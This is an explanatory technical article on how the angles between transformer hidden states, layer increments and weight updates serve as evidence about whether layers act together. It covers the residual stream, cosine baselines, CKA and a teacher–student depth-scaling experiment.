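# Angles between hidden states and between weight updates as evidence of whether transformer layers act together

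## Hidden states, weight updates and the angle between two vectors

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, or list of numbers, and changes that vector step by step in a stack of layers. Training produces a second sequence of vectors. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, also form a very long list, and every training step changes that list a little. The angle between successive vectors in either sequence is easy to compute, and researchers use such angles as evidence about whether layers do similar work, specialise or learn together.

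### The residual stream

Pythia-410M, a small open language model, has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers for each token's vector. A lookup table turns the token into a starting vector, h_0. Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention part gathers information from earlier tokens and produces a vector a_l. Its MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, produces another vector, m_l. The layer adds both to what was there before:

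h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

The result, h_l, is the token's hidden state after layer l. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) treats the sum a_l + m_l as the layer's contribution. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, write the same quantity as the increment Δh_l = h_l − h_(l−1). After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

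Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and all the increments so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), crediting Elhage and colleagues (2021), describes it as a shared communication channel, where each component reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back.

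A layer works on a normalised copy of the stream, which means a copy rescaled to a standard size. The most common method today, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is √(25/2), about 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). Dividing (30, 40) by its own root mean square gives the same result. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries first.

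### A training step

During training the network predicts the next token in a small random sample of text, the minibatch. A number called the loss measures how bad the predictions were. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. An optimiser turns the gradient into a step, P_t, and the weights move against it:

W_(t+1) = W_t − η P_t

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The weight update is ΔW_t = W_(t+1) − W_t. The simplest optimiser uses the gradient as P_t. Others reshape it, and many blend in earlier gradients (momentum). *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same directions but makes them all equally strong.

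A weight matrix is a grid of numbers, and so is an update to it. Placing the rows of an update end to end gives one long vector, so two updates have an angle between them, like any two vectors. Researchers often have only checkpoints saved thousands of steps apart. The difference between two checkpoints, called a checkpoint displacement, is the sum of all the updates between them. The angles between displacements may not resemble the angles between single updates.

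### Cosine and angle

To get the inner product of two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. The cosine is the inner product divided by the two lengths:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It runs from 1 (same direction, 0 degrees) through 0 (right angle, 90 degrees) to −1 (opposite directions, 180 degrees).

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries and starts at h_0 = (3, 4). Layer 1 adds (1, −1), which gives h_1 = (4, 3). The inner product of the two states is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and both have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the angle is 16.3 degrees. If layer 2 also adds (1, −1), the state becomes h_2 = (5, 2), and the angle between h_1 and h_2 is 15.1 degrees. If layer 2 adds (−1, 1) instead, the state returns to (3, 4), and that angle is 16.3 degrees. The angles between successive hidden states are almost the same in both cases, but the angle between the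 two increments is 0 degrees in the first case and 180 degrees in the second. An "angle between layers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which vectors were compared.

### What the length of a vector still does

The angle between two vectors does not depend on their lengths. For hidden states, leaving out length seems to lose little, because normalisation removes it anyway. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) states that RMSNorm(αx) = RMSNorm(x) for any positive α, so a layer's output depends on the direction of the stream and not on its length. Liu and colleagues study angles for this reason, arguing that because normalisation is so widespread, changes in angle capture the essential dynamics.

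The argument is sound for what a layer reads but weaker for the effect of its output, which the layer adds to the raw stream. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that in the usual design nothing normalises the stream itself, and its length grows with depth. An increment of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by only 0.57 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) identifies this as a source of imbalance, since a layer's influence depends on its depth. An increment parallel to the stream hardly turns it and mostly adds length, so every later increment turns the stream less.

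Experiments mostly suggest that a hidden state's direction matters more than its length, with some exceptions. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) took hidden states from the middle layers of Pythia-410M, typically 15 to 25 units long, and moved them a fixed distance, either turning them without changing their length or rescaling them without turning them. At a distance of 1, turning raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. But rescaling did more damage to grammar. At a distance of 5, it cut accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning cut it only to 87.9%. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling also did more damage to the loss, about five times more than turning at small distances.

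That reversal seems odd at first, because RMSNorm removes length exactly. Part of the explanation is probably that later increments turn the stream further once it has shrunk, so a change of length in one layer becomes a change of direction in the next. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the models differ because of the type of normalisation, but LayerNorm, which Pythia uses, also ignores rescaling, so the difference remains unexplained.

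Other work finds a similar split between direction and length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as sentiment and toxicity in the hidden states of seven language models. The classifiers did about as well on states scaled to unit length as on the originals, and close to chance when given only the length. But when Aparin and Gaintseva pushed states strongly towards a concept, letting the length grow modestly improved perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by up to 1.8 times. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) also concludes from eighteen models that direction drives behaviour. He reasons partly that normalisation at every layer limits the length of the stream, which is doubtful for models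 that normalise only the copy each layer reads.

Cosine discards vector length, which sometimes matters. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer is correct from how far its hidden states move. In the Qwen3 reasoning models, replacing distance with cosine made the prediction much worse, and the cosine version that compared states across time often did worse than chance. In two models without that style of reasoning, cosine could match or beat distance.

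### Why 90 degrees is the default reading

Almost any two unrelated vectors in a thousand dimensions are close to perpendicular, so a right angle between them is not the notable coincidence it would be in two or three dimensions.

If one vector of length 1 is fixed and another is equally likely to point in any direction, the cosine between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) contains the main step of the proof. We can rotate the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one, which makes the cosine equal to the first entry of the random vector. That entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, which gives the standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance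 Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution, in which the probability density at a cosine of z is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). For large d, this is very nearly a bell curve. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) converts the spread into degrees for vectors with 384 entries, and the same conversion works for any number of entries.

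| Entries in the vector | Standard deviation of the cosine | Spread around 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.051 | 2.9 degrees |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 1.8 degrees |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.9 degrees |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.06 degrees |

Unrelated vectors are often about 90 degrees apart, so the evidence of a relationship is a departure from 90 degrees. How large the departure must be depends on the number of entries. Between two hidden states with 1,024 entries, a cosine of 0.03 is noise, since about a third of random pairs lie at least that far from zero. Between two updates of a weight matrix with a million entries, the same cosine is 30 standard deviations from zero. In both cases the angle is 88.3 degrees, which most people would round to "perpendicular". If the cosine averages 0.03 over ten thousand tokens, it is hard to explain by chance even for hidden states, provided the tokens are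 reasonably independent.

The 1/√d figure assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is false in a trained network. Vectors may crowd into a small share of the available directions, and chance cosines then spread more widely than 1/√d. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) suggests using one divided by the observed variance of the cosines as an effective number of dimensions. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with increments of 4,096 entries. If all directions were equally likely, a cosine of −0.1 would be a six-sigma event. They built a second baseline from real increments by drawing the outputs of two adjacent layers independently of each other. Against that baseline, a typical case of one layer's increment opposing the previous layer's was only about a three-sigma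 event.

Hidden states have a further problem, which shifts the centre of the baseline and not just its width. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), hidden states in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 sit in a compact cloud far from the origin, so even unrelated states point in similar directions. The paper averages the states for each entry in the model's vocabulary. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the distance from these averages to the centre of the cloud is about 0.8 times the distance from the centre to the origin. By the last layer, the ratio is 0.3. If the deviations from the centre are otherwise unrelated, two such averages should have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.61 (52 degrees) in the earlier layers and 0.92 (23 degrees) in the last. An angle of 50 degrees would then be no evidence that two averages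 are related. Subtracting the centre before taking the cosine, as the paper does, brings the baseline back to about 90 degrees.

Updates to a million weights may not vary in a million independent directions, so a cosine of 0.001 is best treated as the smallest plausible noise level. Chen and colleagues also warn that an angle near 90 degrees between successive updates may reflect the random choice of minibatch rather than the course of training. For comparison, they use the angles between steps computed from different minibatches with the weights frozen.

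### Three meanings of moving together

One way to test whether layers act together is to follow a token's hidden state through a single forward pass of a trained network, with the weights fixed. The angle between Δh_l and Δh_(l+1), the changes made by two successive layers, measures how closely their directions agree.

The angle between consecutive updates, ΔW_t and ΔW_(t+1), can also show whether a single set of weights keeps moving in the same direction during training. This angle isn't tied to a particular token.

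Or it can be about coordination, meaning whether the weights of different layers change together, so that the change in layer 3 at some step helps predict the change in layer 9. A plain angle between the two changes may not exist, because matrices of different sizes give vectors with different numbers of entries. Even when the sizes match, the tenth weight of one layer has no natural counterpart in another.

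Answering one of these questions does not settle any other, as a simplified network shows. Each layer l adds a fixed vector b_l to the stream whatever the input, and b_l is the layer's only set of weights. Suppose all the b_l currently point the same way, so the layers push every token in one direction. Training takes tiny steps, and a single coin toss at each step decides whether all the layers move forwards or all move backwards, each along its own line. The layers' changes are perfectly coordinated, but any one layer's successive updates oppose each other as often as they agree. If each layer instead always moves forwards, with a step size that varies independently of the others, its successive updates all point the same way, but the size of its step does not predict the size of another layer's. Starting with vectors b_l at right angles to each other would change the answer about the forward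 pass but not either training pattern.

Real training could still link the three kinds of movement, because every layer's gradient comes from the same loss on the same minibatch. Testing whether it does requires measuring each kind separately.

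## The angle between hidden states at successive layers

The most direct way to follow a token through a forward pass is to measure how far each layer turns its hidden state. Liu and colleagues define this angle as

θ(h_l, h_(l+1)) = arccos( h_l · h_(l+1) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+1)‖) )

where arccos converts a cosine back into an angle. They use radians, in which π/2 (about 1.57) is a right angle and π is 180 degrees. A model with 24 layers gives 24 such angles for every token, starting with the angle between the starting vector h_0 and h_1.

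### How far one layer can turn the stream

Layer l+1 adds the increment Δh_(l+1) to h_l, so the angle depends on how long the increment is compared with the state and on which way it points. Suppose the increment is at right angles to the state. The old state, the increment and the new state then form a right-angled triangle, with the new state as its longest side, so

tan θ = ‖Δh_(l+1)‖ / ‖h_l‖

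An angle of 0.45 radians (25.8 degrees) therefore means that the increment is about 0.48 times as long as the state.

For increments in other directions, let r be the ratio of the two lengths and c the cosine between the increment and the state. As long as 1 + rc is positive,

tan θ = r √(1 − c²) / (1 + rc)

With r = 0.48, an increment that points partly along the state (c = 0.5) turns it by 18.5 degrees, and one that points partly against it (c = −0.5) turns it by 28.7 degrees. The second angle is about the largest possible for this r, because when r is below 1 the maximum is arcsin r. This limit is the same whether the layer has computed the next word or added noise.

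In large models, increments are usually short compared with the stream. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, studied sixteen language models, averaging the hidden states over each passage of text. In the six models for which they report lengths, the average ratio of an increment's length to that of the resulting state ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-160M (12 layers) to 0.18 in Qwen3.5-27B (64 layers). If the increments were perpendicular to the incoming states, those ratios would correspond to angles of roughly 33 and 10 degrees between successive states.

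A layer can move the hidden state a long way and still turn it only slightly if the state is already long. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B, recording the residual stream before each attention part and each MLP. The cosine between successive states rose with depth, but the states also grew longer and the steps between them larger, most steeply in the final third of the network.

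In an ordinary transformer, later layers must add larger updates as the residual stream grows if every layer is to turn it by the same angle. The redesigned network in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* removes this requirement because a learned gain in each layer sets the angle regardless of the stream's norm. After training, the average gain was almost the same in every layer, so each layer turned the stream by about the same angle.

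### Measurements in Pythia, Qwen and OPT

Liu and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on 4,800 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and measured the angle at each of the 24 layers for about two million token positions. The first and last layers turned the hidden state by close to π/2. For most tokens, the 22 layers in between turned it by similar, much smaller angles, around 0.45 radians.

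An increment must be at least as long as the state to turn it by a full right angle. The first and last layers must therefore either add something much longer than the existing state or cancel a large part of it. Consistent with this, both layers also change the state's length a great deal. However, the Hugging Face library that Liu and colleagues used normally returns the final hidden state after the model's final normalisation. The learned constants in that step can turn the vector by themselves, so the last angle may not be due to the last layer alone.

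An average could hide different kinds of token, so Liu and colleagues treated each token's 24 angles as a point in 24-dimensional space and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. Plotted along the two main directions, the tokens formed two clusters. For comparison, they added two artificial tokens to the plot, both of which turned by π/2 in the first and last layers. One turned by 0.45 radians in each of the 22 middle layers, and the other turned by 0.45 radians in each of the first six of them and not at all in the other sixteen. The cluster near the first artificial token held 99.6% of the real tokens, and the cluster near the second held 0.4%.

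Liu and colleagues checked some of the tokens in the small cluster and found that they were the first tokens of documents. First tokens cannot account for the whole cluster, since it contains about 8,000 tokens (0.4% of two million) and there were only 4,800 documents.

The name "early stop" for the pattern in the small cluster suggests that the network has finished with these tokens. But the angles could also be small because the hidden states are long. In Pythia-410M, Gahtan and colleagues found that the hidden state at the first position becomes up to 42 times as long as the states at other positions, with the peak at layer 9. An increment that turns an ordinary state by 0.45 radians would turn a state 42 times as long by only about 0.01 radians, or 0.7 degrees. The layers could therefore be adding increments of normal size to the first token even though the angle is almost zero.

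Comparing models of different depths is more informative. Across the Pythia family, the first and last angles stayed large, while the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly as 1/depth. Qwen2.5 models behaved similarly. OPT, an older family of language models, fitted this pattern less well. Its last layer did not turn the state by a large angle on average, and its two clusters lay close together. Liu and colleagues suspect that the last few layers in OPT do together what the last layer does alone in the other families.

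Residual addition makes angles small, but it does not necessarily make them fall as 1/depth. Suppose every layer adds an increment of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After l layers the stream has length √l, so the next layer turns it by the angle whose tangent is 1/√l. The average angle then falls roughly as 1/√depth, so a network four times as deep would have angles about half as large, rather than a quarter as large. The deeper Pythia models turn the stream much less per layer than this baseline predicts. The length ratios from Gahtan and colleagues lie between the two rules, falling threefold while depth rises 5.3-fold, but those models come from four different families. The Pythia models also differ in width, which makes it harder to attribute their smaller angles to depth alone.

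### Three hypotheses about depth

Liu and colleagues use these angles to test three hypotheses. One is compositional use of depth, in which each layer builds on the last to reach a new level of abstraction. If so, simple inputs should need fewer layers, and their hidden states should stop changing early. A deeper network should also repeat the early layers of a shallower one and add new levels after them, so there is no reason to expect smaller turns in its early layers. The measurements fit neither prediction, because throughout the middle layers the hidden states of almost every token keep turning, and the turns are smaller in deeper networks.

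This is good evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis, in which every layer adds its own level. Liu and colleagues accept that a looser version could be true, in which each group of layers has a different function and contains many similar layers.

The test for early stopping is also indirect, because a hidden state may keep turning after the network's answer has stopped changing. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answer itself. It tested models on short family stories that require combining between two and ten relationships to work out how two people are related. At each layer, it applied the model's final output step to the hidden state, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer ranked highest so far. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge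 several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. Liu and colleagues counted tokens in different models, so the findings do not conflict, but they show that the depth a model needs can vary with the difficulty of the input.

The other two hypotheses, smooth dynamics and ensemble averaging, both remain possible because both predict small, even angles that fall as 1/depth. Under smooth dynamics, a deeper network follows the same smooth path in more, shorter steps. Under ensemble averaging, every layer approximates the same transformation and contributes a share of it, and that share shrinks as the number of layers grows. The angle θ(h_l, h_(l+1)) gives only the size of each turn, so telling the two hypotheses apart requires the angle between increments, which shows whether successive steps go in the same direction.

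### The path and its two ends

If 22 middle layers each turn the hidden state by 0.45 radians, the turns add up to 9.9 radians, or 567 degrees. The angle between the state that enters the middle layers and the state that leaves them cannot exceed π radians, which is less than a third of that total. The total gives almost no information about where the state ends up.

| Path made of 22 turns of 0.45 radians | Angle between its ends |
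|---|---|
| Every turn continues in the same plane | 153 degrees |
| Every turn goes in a new direction | 84 degrees |
| Every turn reverses the previous one | 0 degrees |

In the first case, the state turns through a full circle and then another 207 degrees, ending 153 degrees from its starting point. In the second, each turn multiplies the cosine between the current and starting states by cos 0.45, about 0.90, so after 22 turns the cosine is 0.10. In the third, the state returns to its starting point after every second turn. A network whose layers undo each other's changes could therefore have the same successive angles as one whose layers keep adding something new.

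A study of successive angles should also report the angle between the first and last hidden states, and preferably the angle between each hidden state and the last. The code Liu and colleagues used saves all of these angles, but their argument rests on the angles between neighbouring layers.

The successive angles alone are enough to rule out a straight path. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) assume that a trained transformer moves each hidden state in a straight line from its first value to its last, and prove that its cosine with the final state then rises at every layer. But along a straight line the successive angles add up to the angle between the ends, which is at most π. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers alone turn a typical token by about three times that amount.

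Jiang and colleagues did observe a rising cosine in DeiT-S, a transformer that classifies images, but a path need not be straight to produce one. Increments of equal length at right angles to each other would give a cosine of √(l/L) between the states at layer l and the last of L layers, which is 0.5 a quarter of the way through and 0.71 halfway through. In DeiT-S, neighbouring layers had similar states, while layers far apart had almost perpendicular ones. Of the three imaginary paths, this most resembles the one that keeps turning in new directions.

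Gahtan and colleagues made the same comparison with distances, dividing the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden states by the total distance travelled between them. A perfectly straight path would score 1, and a path of n equally long, mutually perpendicular steps would score 1/√n. Across models and datasets, this ratio had a correlation of only 0.65 with their summary of how similar the layers' states are, so similarity between layers is a poor substitute for measuring how direct the path is.

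### The angle between an increment and the incoming state

Another measure is the cosine between a layer's increment, Δh_l, and the state it is added to, h_(l−1). If the cosine is positive, the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, and if it is negative, the layer cancels part of it. A cosine of zero means the increment is perpendicular to the stream.

If each of the 22 middle layers of Pythia-410M added a perpendicular increment that turned the residual stream by 0.45 radians, the stream would grow by 11% per layer and end up about ten times as long. To turn the stream by the same angle without changing its length, each increment would need a cosine of about −0.22 with the incoming state. Liu and colleagues report that the middle layers do not change the length much, which suggests that the increments partly cancel the incoming state, although 11% growth in one layer might also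 count as not much.

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) measured this cosine in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged its absolute value over 16 million tokens of text and found that increments are nearly perpendicular to the incoming state at every depth. Without the sign, a layer that strengthens the stream can give the same result as one that cancels part of it. Taking the absolute value also raises the average for unrelated vectors with d entries from zero to about 0.8/√d when all directions are equally likely, or 0.011 for states with 5,120 entries.

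Lombardo and colleagues divide the forward pass into three phases. For each layer they trained a "lens", a linear map that adjusts the hidden state so that the model's final output step can turn it into a prediction. They treated the directions that the lens corrects most strongly as the ones that carry the predictive information. They then scored how closely these sets of directions match between neighbouring layers, from 0 for perpendicular sets to 1 for identical ones. In all eight models the score rises in the early layers, levels off and falls towards the end. They placed the boundaries between phases at the two bends in this curve.

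| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the layers | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Growth per extra layer, Qwen2.5 | 0.11 layers | 0.89 layers | 0.00 layers |
| Growth per extra layer, OLMo2 | 0.26 layers | 0.62 layers | 0.11 layers |
| Absolute cosine with the incoming state | In between in 7 of 8 models | Lowest in 7 of 8 models | Highest in all 8 models |
| Proposed role | Several candidates for the next token enter the stream | One candidate pulls ahead | The winner takes a form that the output step can read |

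In the last phase, the increments also become up to ten times longer. Without knowing the sign of the cosine, we can't tell whether their closer alignment makes them turn the stream more or less than perpendicular increments of the same length would.

Like Liu and colleagues, Lombardo and colleagues find that most of the additional layers in a deeper model join the middle, where the increments are closest to perpendicular. Liu and colleagues think that these middle layers mostly do the same work and average out errors, while Lombardo and colleagues think that they raise one candidate above its competitors. During phase 2, the share of positions where the lens's top prediction matches the model's final choice rises from about a third to 56%. This gradual improvement is compatible with both accounts.

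The number of phases also depends partly on the method, which looks for one boundary in each half of the network and would find two in almost any curve. Single-peaked curves do fit the scores well, which supports the overall shape but not sharp boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they did not remove or replace any layer to see the effect.

### Comparison with centred kernel alignment

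Many studies of layer similarity use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of an angle for each token. CKA compares how two layers arrange a whole set of inputs. To calculate it, run n inputs through the model and write their hidden states at one layer as the rows of a matrix H. Subtract the average of each column, so that the states are centred on zero, and do the same at the other layer to get H′. Then

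CKA = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent calculation is easier to picture. For each layer, make a table of the inner products between every pair of centred states. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the inputs have similar relationships to each other at both layers.

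CKA and the angle θ can disagree in either direction. If a layer applied one rotation that turned every hidden state by 90 degrees, θ would be 90 degrees but CKA would be 1, because rotating all the states together leaves their inner products unchanged. Suppose instead that every state has a shared part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, an individual part of length 1. If a layer replaced each individual part with an unrelated one, the cosine would still be about 100/101, which is an angle of about 8 degrees. But CKA would be close to zero with enough inputs, because it removes the shared part.

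Cosine similarity and CKA often agree. In DeiT-S, Jiang and colleagues found that the average cosine and CKA with the last layer follow the same trend. They attribute this to residual connections, which carry the old state forward unchanged and so limit how much the whole set of states can rotate. To test this explanation, they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. CKA and cosine agreed in networks with residual connections, but without those connections CKA followed neither the cosine nor the accuracy of predictions made from each layer. However, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the average state before calculating cosines, so their results do not show that CKA agrees with the uncentred angles that Liu and colleagues measured.

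For language models, Gahtan and colleagues combine the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, the effective depth:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

Here L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers that are k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D equals L if the layers' states are all unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

When Gahtan and colleagues replaced CKA with cosine in seven models, the effective depth per layer rose in every one, from about 0.039 to 0.041 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.071 to 0.137 in OLMo-2-1B. They say the order of the models did not change, which is only broadly true. Among the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B has the highest value by CKA and the lowest by cosine. All five values are small by either measure, so the choice of measure affects the ranking of similar models more than the conclusion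 that their layers have similar states.

That conclusion also needs a baseline. If every layer adds an equally large increment unrelated to all the others, the CKA between layers i and j (with i the earlier) is i/j, and the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1). This is below 2 however many layers the network has, even though no layer duplicates what another adds. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this value. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it when Gahtan and colleagues scaled each token's hidden state to the same length before averaging.

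Untrained networks with random weights give similar results. In nine models, the trained and untrained versions differed in effective depth per layer by at most 0.018, although the relative change was up to about a third and varied in direction. Training made the hidden states more similar to each other in Qwen3.5-2B and less similar in Llama-3.1-8B.

Gahtan and colleagues also tested the role of the residual connection by weakening it. They trained small 12-layer models on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time, and multiplied the residual stream by a fixed factor before each addition. With a factor of 1, as in an ordinary transformer, the average CKA between neighbouring layers was 0.96. With a factor of 0.75, it was 0.95, and the model still learned well. Factors of 0.5 and 0.25 lowered it to 0.84 and 0.52, but those models learned little more than how often each character occurs.

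## The angle between what successive layers add

A path that keeps turning the same way and a path that doubles back on itself can have identical angles between successive hidden states. To tell them apart, Liu and colleagues also measure the angle between what two neighbouring layers add:

θ(Δh_l, Δh_(l+1)) = arccos( Δh_l · Δh_(l+1) / (‖Δh_l‖ ‖Δh_(l+1)‖) )

A model with 24 layers gives 23 of these angles for every token. At 0 degrees, both layers move the hidden state in the same direction. At 180 degrees, the later layer undoes some or all of what the earlier one did. At 90 degrees, the later layer neither continues nor reverses what the earlier one did.

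Suppose each layer turns the hidden state by 0.45 radians, like a typical middle layer of Pythia-410M, without changing its length. Neighbouring increments are then 26 degrees apart if every turn continues in the same plane, 180 degrees apart if every turn reverses the previous one, and 93 degrees apart if every turn goes in a new direction. The last angle is slightly more than a right angle because a layer that keeps the length fixed must cancel a little of the existing state, including what the previous layer has just added.

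### What each hypothesis predicts

Let ℓ be the number of layers and s = l/ℓ the relative depth of layer l, so that s runs from 0 to 1. Under smooth dynamics, s acts like time, and each layer takes one short step along a path:

h(s + 1/ℓ) = h(s) + f(s)/ℓ

Here f(s) is the velocity of the hidden state. On a smooth path, the velocity changes only slightly from one layer to the next, by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ. Neighbouring increments should therefore be nearly parallel, and doubling the number of layers ℓ should halve the angle between them.

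If the increments are independent, the angle between successive ones should be close to 90 degrees at every depth. For hidden states with 1,024 entries, the angle would vary by about 1.8 degrees by chance alone.

Ensemble averaging is harder to pin down. Suppose that all the layers approximate the same total change T, and that layer l adds (T + ε_l)/ℓ, where ε_l is its own error. If the errors have equal lengths and are perpendicular to T and to each other, then

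cos θ = ‖T‖² / (‖T‖² + ‖ε‖²)

The increments add up to T plus a leftover error of length ‖ε‖/√ℓ, so the angle between increments in this idealised ensemble depends on how accurate each layer is.

| Length of each layer's error, relative to T | Angle between increments | Error left after averaging 24 layers, relative to T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 degrees | 10% |
| 1 | 60 degrees | 20% |
| 2 | 78 degrees | 41% |
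| 4.4 | 87 degrees | 90% |

If layers act as an ensemble, their increments are nearly perpendicular only when each increment is mostly error, and the average of 24 such increments would still be poor. An accurate ensemble of this size should have clearly aligned increments, unless most of the error lies in directions that do not affect the model's predictions. A right angle between increments is therefore stronger evidence against smooth dynamics than for ensemble averaging.

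Compositional use of depth does not require any particular angle between what successive layers add. A layer that writes a new feature could add it in almost any direction, and most directions are nearly perpendicular to what the previous layer added.

### The missing reference

Liu and colleagues measured the angle between neighbouring increments in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT models. The angle was typically large, so neighbouring increments were only weakly correlated, and they judged this inconsistent with smooth dynamics. But they said the result was not definitive, because they lacked a calibrated reference.

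Random vectors show what to expect from independent increments, but not what a trained network would look like if it had learned a smooth transformation, since training is imperfect and the network has a limited number of layers. Liu and colleagues investigated this by training small networks on data whose origin they controlled.

### A teacher with 128 layers

In their experiment, a student network learns from data generated by a teacher network. Both are residual networks without attention, and their hidden states have 32 entries. Each layer normalises a copy of the state, passes it through a small MLP and adds the result back to the state.

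The input is a list of 32 random numbers. The teacher passes it through 128 layers and turns the final state into probabilities for 128 possible outputs. The students have between 6 and 48 layers and train for 40,000 steps to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Each student's hidden state is as wide as the teacher's, so any remaining error must come from how the student transforms the state, not from a lack of room to represent it.

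Liu and colleagues varied two properties of the teacher:

- **Weights.** In some teachers, all 128 layers have the same weights, so the hidden state follows a nearly smooth path. In others, every layer has its own random weights, and the path resembles a random walk. The layers of the student learn their own weights in both cases.
- **Temperature.** The teacher divides its output scores by this number before converting them into probabilities. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, so the probabilities concentrate on a few outputs. The experiment used 16 temperatures from 0.01 to 1.

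They then fitted the students' final loss to c/ℓ^α plus a constant, where ℓ is the depth. The exponent α measures how quickly the loss falls as layers are added. Doubling the depth halves the part of the loss that depends on depth if α is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if α is 3.

With independent teacher weights, the exponent was close to 1 at every temperature. With tied weights, it rose from about 1 at low temperatures to about 3 at high ones. Liu and colleagues attributed the lower exponent at low temperatures to incomplete training. At a temperature of 1, the exponent was also near 1 early in training and approached 3 later. At low temperatures, the loss was still falling when training stopped, even in longer runs of 80,000 steps.

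To study the angles in students that had finished learning, they trained another set to match the teacher's final hidden state directly. When the teacher had independent weights, each layer of the students turned the state by a similar amount, and the average turn fell as 1/depth. Increments from neighbouring layers were close to 90 degrees apart. These results resemble those from the language models.

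When the teacher had tied weights, the angles between increments were smaller but "still far away from zero". Liu and colleagues suggest limited training or symmetries in the network as reasons. Another reason may be that the student is trained only on the final state, so it can reach that state by a more crooked path than the teacher's.

These students supply the missing reference, but they also weaken the original argument, because they show that a network can learn from a smooth teacher without having nearly parallel increments. A large angle in a language model therefore does not rule out smooth dynamics. To rule them out, the angle would have to be larger than in a comparable smooth student. A student of width 32 is a rough comparison for a language model of width 1,024, since the angles between even random increments with 32 entries would vary by about 10 degrees around 90 degrees.

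### How errors add up over depth

The exponents of 1 and 3 come from an argument about how errors accumulate. When a student follows a smooth teacher, each student layer replaces a stretch of the teacher's path, of length 1/ℓ in relative depth, with one straight step. Over that stretch, the teacher's velocity changes by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ. Multiplying this change by the length of the stretch gives an error proportional to 1/ℓ² for each layer.

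If all ℓ errors point the same way, the length of their sum is proportional to ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical length of their sum is proportional to √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss is lowest when the student's final state matches the teacher's, so near that point it rises with the square of the total error. The loss therefore falls as 1/ℓ² if the errors point the same way and as 1/ℓ³ if they are independent.

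The same steps apply to the other sources of error. An incompletely trained layer has the wrong velocity, which gives an error proportional to 1/ℓ. In ensemble averaging, each layer estimates the whole transformation and contributes 1/ℓ of its estimate, and therefore 1/ℓ of its error.

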